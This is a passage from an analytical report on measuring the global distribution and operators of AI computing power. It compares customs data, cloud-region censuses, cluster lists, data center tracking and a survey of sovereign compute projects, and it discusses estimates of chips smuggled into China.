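The most ambitious attempt to do all this worldwide is Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz released on October 27, 2026. The explorer, which Epoch AI updated on November 12, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data matter most for China, because import records omit Huawei chips made and installed there.

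According to the explorer, an estimated 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The share relevant to foreign deployments is the remaining 18% or so, which covers all other countries combined.

何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on the release, writes that the United States acquired 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, so its lead was still growing. 何 also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

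The 78% figure also allows a rough check on the trend. If the 72% covers everything up to mid-2026, and the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 would account for about 37% of the total, and the American share before that would have been about 68% or 69%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which 何 also reports, put the United States at about 75% of "frontier" AI capacity at the end of 2025. The two figures may cover different sets of hardware, but the gap between them suggests that a difference of five percentage points between countries' shares may not be meaningful.

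Saying that chips "ended up in" a country is a stronger claim than saying they "were shipped to" it. To support the stronger claim with customs data, an analyst has to exclude ordinary computers, track the hardware past its first port, and convert dollars into computing power at the right price. The raw customs totals show how large these adjustments have to be.

### How far the raw totals are from the answer

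De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, that spending on AI infrastructure has supported world trade since early 2025. They measure AI trade by adding up trade under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), which contains the numbers behind the charts, this total includes products unrelated to AI and omits AI products that fall under other codes.

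From January to July 2025, the world imported about $322 billion of goods under the three codes. The United States took 40% of that, China and Hong Kong together 25%, the European Union 8% and Mexico 6%. These shares are far from 72% and 10%. The periods differ, and Epoch AI adds domestic production, but most of the gap probably comes from three problems that we can roughly adjust for.

The trade codes that cover AI servers also cover ordinary computers. World imports under these codes already averaged $23 billion a month in 2022, when AI servers were still a small part of the market, and averaged $46 billion in early 2025. If trade in ordinary equipment had stayed at its 2022 level, it would make up half of the later total. But that trade fluctuates, and total imports fell to about $16 billion in February 2023, before the boom in AI servers. Subtracting each country's 2022 average is still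 a reasonable way to isolate the growth that AI probably caused, and it raises the American share from 40% to 52%.

Some imported hardware is later shipped on to another country. Mexico's imports have more than doubled since 2022, but Mexico assembles many servers for American buyers, and those servers are counted again when they enter the United States. Leaving Mexico out brings the American share to 55%. This also excludes hardware for any data centers in Mexico, but that must be a small amount compared with what goes to its factories.

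The last adjustment is for the price of computing power. If China and Hong Kong paid the H20's price per H100e for everything they imported, while everyone else paid the H100 price of $25,000, then each dollar China and Hong Kong spent bought less than a third as much computing power as a dollar spent elsewhere.

| Share of the total (rounded) | United States | China and Hong Kong | Everyone else |
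|---|---|---|---|
| Raw imports, January–July 2025 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| After subtracting 2022 averages | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| After also leaving out Mexico | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| After also adjusting for price | 69% | 11% | 21% |

The result is encouragingly close to Epoch AI's figures, but some of the agreement must be luck. China didn't import only H20s. Seven months is a short window, and it includes March 2025, when imports by China and Hong Kong jumped from $8.8 billion to $18.7 billion. The United States imposed a license requirement on the H20 the following month, so some buyers may have been stocking up. Using the lower price of $17,700 for everyone else would change the final row to about 71% and 8%.

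The table is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. China's share barely changes until the price adjustment, which cuts it by more than half. The share for everyone else falls from 35% to 17%, then rises to 21%, so an estimate of foreign deployments depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with the foreign countries themselves.

### Parts, racks and transit hubs

Leaving out one country corrects only roughly for transit, and a proper count has to follow the hardware. For example, Taiwan might ship circuit boards with 72 AI chips, worth $2.5 million, to the United States. An American company might then send them to Mexico, where a factory builds them into a rack of servers and ships it back at a value of $3.5 million. American imports would total $6 million for a machine worth $3.5 million, and world imports would total $8.5 million. The same chips would be counted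 three times, first as parts under 8473.30 when they arrive from Taiwan, then as parts again when they enter Mexico, and finally as a complete system under 8471.50 when they return to the United States.

Subtracting exports from imports corrects the American total, since $2.5 million in, $2.5 million out and $3.5 million in again leaves $3.5 million. But the same method makes Mexico appear to have lost $1 million of AI hardware, because it imported $2.5 million and exported $3.5 million. Its exports are worth more because they include the factory's work and the other components in the rack. Counting chips avoids this error, since Mexico imported 72 and exported 72. An analyst therefore has to convert values into chips before subtracting, using different prices for a board and a finished rack, so the result is still subject to all the uncertainty about prices.

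Malaysia's imports are harder to interpret than Mexico's because Malaysia both assembles servers and hosts many data centers. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, since 2023. The American server maker Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there in late 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. A board that enters Malaysia could go to one of these factories and leave within weeks, or it could stay in a nearby data center for years. The import record would be the same either way. Only later export records can distinguish the two cases, and their accuracy depends on Malaysian exporters declaring the right code and destination.

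As AEI points out, United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip shipped through Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an import twice, even if no factory in Hong Kong works on it. The Federal Reserve data group the two together, but adding up their imports doesn't by itself remove shipments between them from the total.

Trade routes can also change suddenly. In November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new American export rules, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of Financial Times reporting. If the halt lasts, the four countries' imports will fall sharply, but the chips already installed there will keep running. Monthly imports measure additions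 to the stock of chips, not its total size.

### When two countries record the same shipment

Mirror statistics compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's, since every legal shipment should appear in both. The two records never match exactly, even for honest trade. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two countries may put the same product under different codes.

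Trade between Taiwan and the United States is a good test because both governments publish detailed figures and neither has much reason to hide AI servers from the other. These totals are sums of the monthly figures in the Federal Reserve data.

| Code | Taiwan's exports, 2024 | U.S. imports, 2024 | Taiwan's exports, Jan–Jul 2025 | U.S. imports, Jan–Jul 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $19.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
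| 8471.80 | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion | $9.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| **All three** | **$54.5 billion** | **$47.6 billion** | **$61.5 billion** | **$59.4 billion** |

In 2025 the two countries' totals differ by only about 3%, but Taiwan recorded almost four times as much under 8471.80 as the United States did, and less than half as much under 8473.30. The most likely explanation is that Taiwanese exporters classify accelerator cards as units of a computer, while American importers classify the same cards as parts. Under 8471.80 alone, Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States in 2024 exceeded recorded American imports from Taiwan by $25 billion.

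Trade records for Malaysia and China show the opposite pattern. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Freight and insurance can't explain much of this gap. If they added 10% to the value, the $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. Shipping delays also can't matter much over two years. A more serious possibility is that the two sides record the same goods under different codes, since Taiwanese and American records disagree by even more than a factor of six in some months without anyone suspecting smuggling. Comparing the totals for all computer codes would test this by showing whether the gap shrinks.

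The gap could also come from trade through a third country. Customs offices generally record imports by country of origin and exports by the last known destination. If a factory in Johor builds a server and sells it to a trader in Singapore, who resells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. The two records differ even though both are correct. The server may be an ordinary one that is legal to sell to China, or it may contain restricted chips. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would help show how much of the gap comes from such resales.

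Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" about $3 billion of smuggled chips, and that wording seems right. The gap is proportionally large and lies on a route that investigators already suspected. Its direction also makes sense, since a seller in Malaysia has more reason to hide a restricted export than a buyer in China has to hide the import. But the gap alone doesn't establish what the shipments contained.

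If all $3.2 billion was restricted AI hardware valued at the makers' prices, it would amount to between 128,000 H100e (at $25,000 each) and 209,000 (at $15,300 each). But smuggled chips often resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so if Chinese importers declared what they paid, the total could be as low as 64,000 H100e.

### Correcting for diverted chips

Diversion shifts computing power from one country's count to another's without changing the world total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

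The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips covered by indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and cases that never became public, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimates China's internal resale market from the number of sellers and how much each sells, and gives 700,000. The largest unknown is how many cases go undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter become public, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are close to that, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

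Other estimates are similar. CNAS researchers estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on CNAS's, and Epoch AI's model of the resale market also follows CNAS.

Excluding diverted chips, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power. Adding 660,000 H100e of diverted chips raises that to around 8% or 9%, with a range of about 6% to 13%. The other foreign countries have about 3.6 million H100e if they hold 18% of a world total of 20 million. If those 3.6 million still include all of the diverted chips, removing them would cut the figure by 18% at the median estimate and by 44% at the top of the range.

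That is the worst case, because Chinese customs offices have evidently recorded some of these chips as imports. A count that uses Chinese import data may already include those chips in China's total. In that case, subtracting all 660,000 from other countries would remove some chips twice.

Data companies sell records of individual shipments for some countries. These are much more specific than national totals but cover far less trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes paying $1.7 million for 56 chips, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 450 chips, less than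 a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. The records are good evidence that chips are diverted but almost no evidence of how many. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

Import records don't establish where chips are installed, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and late 2025. Nvidia's checks at the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 might be in storage, at sites that Nvidia didn't check, or in China. No court has established which, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chips, they amount to about 111,000 H100e, which is a large amount for any one host country to gain or lose.

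### The importer and the owner

Even perfect customs records would not show who owns the chips. Suppose two identical racks arrive in Johor from Taiwan on the same day, one for Microsoft and the other for a Malaysian company in a government-backed program. Both have the same customs code, origin and value, so the published statistics add them together. A separate code for AI accelerators would make that total more accurate, but it would not show how much went to each buyer.

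Customs entries name an importer, and customs offices can see that name, though the public usually can't. But the importer may be a server maker, a distributor or a leasing company acting for someone else. Megaspeed is publicly known as an importer, but that doesn't settle who is behind its purchases, because C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. And if an importer later sells its servers to another company in the same country, customs offices don't record the sale, because the servers don't cross a border.

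## Where the data centers stand

Data centers don't move, and the company running a large one is often public knowledge. Counting them can therefore show both the host country and the operator, which sales figures and customs statistics can't do. But researchers can't tell from outside how many AI chips a building holds, so they rely on what they can observe, such as a cloud company's list of products, a press release, a row of cooling fans or a power connection. Their answers differ greatly depending on which they use.

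### Cloud regions

Cloud companies group connected data centers near the same city into a region. A customer who rents an AI chip has to choose a region, and the company's ordering pages show which chips are available in each one.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used those pages to take a census, as of October 2023, of the cloud regions run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each region, they recorded whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the H100, the older A100 and V100, and two versions Nvidia had made for China. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. Most of the world's countries had no public cloud region.

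China had 27 of the 101 regions, the United States had 22, and 52 were elsewhere, including three in Hong Kong, which the census treats separately. But the American regions had better chips. Eight of the nine regions that offered H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. Thirteen countries offered only the V100, a 2017 chip that the researchers consider better suited to running models than to training them.

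The census counts each region once, whether it has eight chips or 80,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, and none could or would say how many chips any region had. The experts generally expected American regions to have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. China's lead in the number of regions is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power it has.

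The census also omits Google's TPUs, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland had one cloud region and no AI chips by this count, but the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. Smuggled chips would probably be missing too. One expert argued that any in China would be in private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly broke the export rules could lose its legal business with Nvidia.

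The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that public clouds are easier to measure than private clusters or government facilities, which often publish little. The OECD's *AI compute* describes a newer version in which software queries the cloud companies' systems directly. It covers individual zones within regions and rates each zone by the best chip it offers. This makes the data more current and detailed, but a zone with one server of H200s gets the same rating as a zone with thousands of them.

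### Who runs the regions

The first census mapped data centers by territory but didn't analyze the nationality of the companies involved. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a second census by the same three researchers, examines how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. It adds three European cloud companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, for a total of nine companies that represent about 70% of the global market.

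ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine companies had 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, though some other news reports say 32. Twenty-four of the countries had at least some chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China had 22 and the European Union had 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

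Comparing the two censuses doesn't give a reliable trend. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but none of the three was on the 2025 list. The cloud companies may have withdrawn those old chips, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted. China's fall from 27 regions to 22 could have a similar explanation.

The figures on operators are more relevant to who owns the chips abroad. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies run 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies together run 95% of them.

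These totals also allow a rough estimate of foreign deployments, assuming that American companies run all 26 regions in the United States and Chinese companies run all 22 in China.

| Operators | AI regions worldwide | In their home country (assumed) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 87 | 26 | 61 |
| Chinese | 39 | 22 | 17 |
| European | 6 | – | 6 |
| **Total** | **132** | **48** | **84** |

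On that assumption, American companies run 61 of the 84 regions outside the United States and China, or 73%. That share would be lower if American companies run some of the regions in China, and higher if Chinese companies run some in the United States.

The census shows that, among the largest public clouds, American companies have by far the widest presence abroad. But it includes only nine cloud companies, so it can't establish that American hyperscalers own 73% of the AI chips abroad. It leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave, and any sovereign project that none of the nine runs. That excludes most sovereign buyers, so the census can't show that they are small. ITPro quotes the researchers' warning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

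The chips come from even fewer countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford census, attributes over 95% of AI accelerators to American chipmakers and lists only the United States and China as having domestic suppliers. The census doesn't count chips, so the 95% is presumably a share of regions or of product listings.

### Lists of known clusters

Another approach is to list groups of chips and estimate the computing power of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system had to be on one campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time.

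The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time, and searched by country. A language model extracted possible systems from more than 20,000 websites. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used company announcements and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily.

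The listed systems that were operating as of March 2025 had 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Pilz and colleagues put the American share of total performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

China's share of the computing power in the same list of machines depends on the precision measured. American computing power is five times China's by those percentages, but almost eight times by the H100e figures (850,000 against 110,000). The percentages measure 16-bit arithmetic, while the H100e figures use the lowest precision that each chip supports, down to 8 bits. The Chinese systems probably have more chips that gain little from the lower precision.

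The larger problem is coverage, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at 10% to 20% of existing capacity. They found about half of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's, and they have little data on Google's TPUs. They still consider the country shares reliable because they checked them against other data. This seems reasonable for the American share, but the share for foreign deployments is much more sensitive to missing clusters. If the list contains about 1.1 million H100e and a tenth of that is foreign, adding one more foreign cluster of 100,000 H100s would raise the foreign share to over 17%.

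Companies owned about 80% of the computing power on the list in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019, while governments and universities owned about 15%. The true public share was probably smaller, since governments tend to publicize their machines more than companies do. Much of the public computing power belongs to American national laboratories, so foreign governments directly own only a small part of the total. But the list counts privately owned sovereign projects as private unless a government provided more than a quarter of the money.

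Epoch AI has deprecated *GPU clusters*, the public version of the list, and now directs readers to a newer database of large data centers.

### Permits, satellite images and cooling fans

The newer database relies less on what owners announce. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, researchers find sites through news reports, other databases and satellite images, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Repeated images show when builders clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling. Local permits often list the generators and sometimes include blueprints.

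The cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit implied about 212 megawatts. Estimates don't typically agree this closely, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

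A data center's power can be used to estimate how many chips it holds. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), a copy of Epoch AI's data from September, includes a building in southern Norway where CoreWeave leases 42 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that the building is full of Nvidia B200s. Each needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, so the building would hold about 20,100 chips, equivalent to about 50,800 H100s. If it held H100s instead, at about 1,466 watts each, the same power would support only 28,700 of them.

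Epoch AI often has to infer which chip model a site uses from its estimates of what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. If those ownership estimates have the wrong mix of chips, the site estimates will too, so the two datasets are not fully independent checks on each other.

The database has grown quickly. When it launched in November 2025, it had 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (power for the computing equipment).

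Most of those sites are still in the United States. Many countries publish fewer permits online, and sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss but could hold a lot of computing power in total. Standard Amazon data centers are a problem everywhere because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to improve the geographic balance. This makes the database more useful for studying individual countries, but it skews national shares calculated by adding up the sites.

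The database suits the ownership grid well because one entry can give a site's host country, owner and H100e, the three facts the grid requires. The Norwegian building goes in Norway's row and the neocloud column. A Melbourne site with 18,400 B300s, or about 46,500 H100e, goes in Australia's row, but it could go in either the neocloud or the sovereign column because its owner, Firmus, is one of the regional neoclouds that Nvidia named when describing its sovereign business.

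Other entries are for foreign-owned chips in the United States, which don't count toward the foreign total. The Dutch neocloud Nebius, for example, owns 22,500 B300s in Vineland, New Jersey, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the likely user.

A data center's owner is generally easier to identify than its users, because cloud companies often keep their agreements with AI developers secret. Epoch AI, for example, calls its identification of OpenAI as a user of the Norwegian site "speculative".

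### Megawatts

Market research firms and international organizations have measured data centers by power capacity since before the AI boom. The best-known figures for the largest operators come from one of these firms, Synergy Research Group. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data centers outside the United States, cites a Synergy count of 1,136 hyperscale data centers worldwide, with 54% of total capacity in the United States.

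That leaves 46% for the rest of the world, including China, but this is a share of hyperscale data center capacity, not of AI chips. Hyperscale data centers also store photographs, deliver video and run ordinary business software. A country could have many megawatts of this capacity and very few AI chips.

Synergy's figure also excludes many of the buildings where neoclouds and sovereign projects might rent space. Co-location companies provide a building, power and cooling, and their customers bring the computers. The World Bank reports that high-income countries had 77% of the world's co-location capacity in June 2025. Like Synergy's figure, this one doesn't separate AI chips from other computers, since a megawatt may power either AI chips or a bank's ordinary servers.

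Even in data centers built for AI, electrical power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. The following figures come from Epoch AI, the last three from the September copy of its data.

| Site | Host country | Chip owner | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
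| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave | 42 MW | 50,800 | 1,210 |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | Firmus | 41 MW | 46,500 | 1,130 |
| Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | 169 MW | 31,900 | 190 |

Alibaba's site has four times the electrical power of CoreWeave's Norwegian building but an estimated less than two-thirds of the computing power, because Epoch AI believes Alibaba's site uses Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. New Carlisle also has more electrical power than Abilene but less computing power. Ranking sites by megawatts would therefore favor countries and companies with less efficient chips.

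### Why the counts disagree

Depending on the count, between 10% and 64% of the world's AI infrastructure is outside both the United States and China.

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Cloud regions with AI chips | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 | Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% | 17% | 64% |
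| Synergy, as cited in 2025 | Hyperscale capacity, AI and other | 54% | – | – |
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Performance of known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The differences mostly come from what each source counts. Cloud companies open regions in many countries partly because services such as voice assistants work better when the servers are near the users. Training doesn't need to be near users and benefits from having many chips in one place. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed said that a company would rather have "a few super units" than spread training capacity everywhere. But a count of regions gives a small site in Bahrain or Chile the same weight as an enormous one in Virginia.

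Customs-based estimates put 72% of AI computing power in the United States and about 18% outside both the United States and China. If all of this computing power were in the regions that Hawkins and colleagues counted, the average American region would have roughly 13 times as much as the average region outside the two countries. The real ratio is probably lower, because much of the American computing power is in private clusters outside those regions, such as xAI's.

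Synergy's American share falls between the others. Unlike a count of regions, capacity reflects the size of the buildings, but it includes ordinary computing, which is probably more spread out geographically than AI. Computing power is the right unit for comparing who has the AI chips, but the sources that use it have the least complete coverage abroad. The Oxford census covers many countries but gives no quantities.

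### A ranking that counted plans

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data center company TRG Datacenters, gives very different figures. It puts the United States at 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia at 7.2 million. China is seventh with 400,000, behind France and India. The ranking is based on 746 entries in Epoch AI's cluster list.

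These can't all be installed chips, because the ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI's later ownership figures imply about 20 million at the end of 2025. Even using the higher figure, at least 59 million of the 79 million didn't exist at the end of 2025.

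The ranking's own numbers for the Emirates are also inconsistent with each other. TRG Datacenters credits the country with about 188,000 AI chips, but to reach the computing power it lists, each chip would have to equal 123 H100s. A B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips at the time, equals about 2.5. The mismatch is possibly because some entries give a project's expected computing power without a number of chips.

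The likely cause is that the list includes planned clusters as well as existing ones. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains that planned clusters are marked "Planned" in the status field, and that another field identifies the entries suitable for standard analysis. Those entries must be existing or decommissioned, at least likely to be real, on a single site, and not probable duplicates. In the version that Epoch AI documents, 482 entries pass. TRG Datacenters used 746 entries, so at least 264 of them would fail one or more of these tests, and it describes no filter for removing planned sites.

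Duplicates could account for only a little of the excess. The systems on the list that were operating in March 2025 had a little over 1 million H100e in total, so counting every one of them twice would have added only about another million. Planned sites are the only plausible source of tens of millions more. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses only the 482 existing clusters, gives the United States 77.6% of computing power, China 10.8%, and all other countries combined 11.6%. TRG Datacenters' ranking gives the Emirates alone 29%.

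Satellite tracking of one large Emirati project supports this explanation. As of November 23, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no operating AI chips at the site. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100e there in early 2028, less than a tenth of the ranking's 2025 figure for the country.

The error greatly affects the estimated split between hyperscalers and sovereign buyers. In TRG Datacenters' ranking, countries other than the United States and China have 49% of the computing power, mostly because of a few very large projects in the Gulf and South Korea. Anyone who took those figures as installed chips would greatly overestimate what national programs have already built.

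To estimate what is running now, an analyst has to remove replaced entries and decommissioned systems as well as planned sites. Epoch AI creates a new entry when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, and 30 of the 482 entries have a later version that is already running.

The newer database also contains projections, so the same mistake is possible with it. In the September 2026 copy, the sites had about 13.9 million H100e installed and would have 64 million if all projected construction were finished.

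## Who operates data centers outside the United States

Epoch AI's list of large sites is least complete outside the United States, where the split between American cloud companies and national buyers has to be measured. Two other sources are better suited to foreign sites. One is a collection of data center announcements from outside the United States that records which company runs each project. The other is the hyperscalers' annual reports, which divide their property between the United States and the rest of the world.

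### A survey of 775 projects

Aris Richardson of RAND, an American research organization, and seven co-authors collected the data for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* In mid-2024 they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had "any sovereign compute projects", giving data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. If the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They took their data from the underlying articles, not the AI's summaries, and recorded 26 variables for each project, including the owner, the operator, the investment and, in the few cases where it was public, the number of chips.

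*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and the version presented at a 2026 conference has the same figures. The data therefore predate the 2025 agreements to build large AI data centers in the Gulf, as well as most of the AI computing power now in use.

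The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it had supplied only money or hardware. They started from a list of well-known companies that they treated as operators by default, then checked each case.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
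| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run few of the projects, but by these percentages their average project is worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. The ratio is rough because many projects had no published investment figure, so they were included in the number of projects but added nothing to the total value.

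The study also says that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value, which is slightly too high. That figure combines the American 48% and the Chinese 5%, but Chinese companies operated only about 1% of the value outside China. The other 4% was in China, where those companies are domestic. With that correction, foreign companies operated about 49% of the value and domestic ones about 15%.

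### The projects with no known operator

The largest gap in the table is its last row. A quarter of the value of AI projects has no identified operator, and any of it could be American-run. If *q* is the fraction of that unidentified value that American companies run, their true share of AI value is

0.56 + 0.25 × *q*

The same formula works for all projects, with 0.48 and 0.36 in place of 0.56 and 0.25.

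| Assumption about unidentified projects | American share of AI value | American share of all value |
|---|---|---|
| None are American-run | 56% | 48% |
| They resemble the identified ones | 75% | 75% |
| All are American-run | 81% | 84% |

Foreign companies would still have a majority of the value of AI projects if every unidentified project had a domestic operator, because the domestic share would be only 44%. The majority is less certain for all projects combined, since domestic operators, including Chinese companies in China, could in principle reach 51%.

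The researchers think they may have underestimated the American role, partly because planned projects often have no announced operator yet. That is possible, but the unidentified projects don't look much like the American ones. They make up 48% of AI projects but only 25% of the value, so the average one is worth about a quarter as much as an American-run AI project and less than half as much as a domestic one. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were also on the researchers' default list and generally publicize their foreign investments, so a project that one of them runs is less likely to have no operator listed in the data.

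Both points suggest that the true American-run share of AI value in this sample is below 75%. If the unidentified value is half as likely to be American-run as the identified value, the share is about 65%. That assumption is a guess, so the bounds of 56% and 81% are more reliable. The bounds apply only to the published dollar values of projects in the sample.

### Operators, owners and suppliers

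The default list of American companies includes hyperscalers as well as IBM, Dell, the software company VMware, and the co-location company Equinix. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle appeared most often among the American companies, so they probably account for most of the American-run value, but the study doesn't give their combined share.

A data center's operator may also not be its owner. The collection included similar numbers of private, public and mixed projects, and most of the compute clouds were public-private partnerships. If a government owns such a cloud and Microsoft runs it, the study counts it as American. Sovereign buyers may therefore own some of what American companies run, so the 56% and the 19% don't separate hyperscalers from sovereign buyers.

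Counting any role, such as owner, funder or hardware supplier, American companies took part in projects with 93% of the AI value, far more than they operate. The 37 percentage points between 56% and 93% must come from projects with a domestic operator or no identified operator. Projects with no identified operator can account for at most 25 points, so at least 12 must come from projects that a domestic company runs with an American partner or supplier. That is well over half of all the AI value with a domestic operator. All the AI projects whose chip type the researchers could identify used chips designed in the United States.

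The study could link investment to an American or Chinese operator in 39 countries. Of these, 26 had only American operators, eight had only Chinese operators, and five had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had large investments with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

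### Legal reach through operators

Richardson and colleagues care about operators because a government can give orders to its own companies. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, including in data centers, and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data center in Norway that an American company runs can therefore be subject to both Norwegian and American law.

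The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets US authorities with a valid legal order obtain data from a provider under American jurisdiction even if the provider stores it in another country. China also has laws that require its companies to hand over data held abroad.

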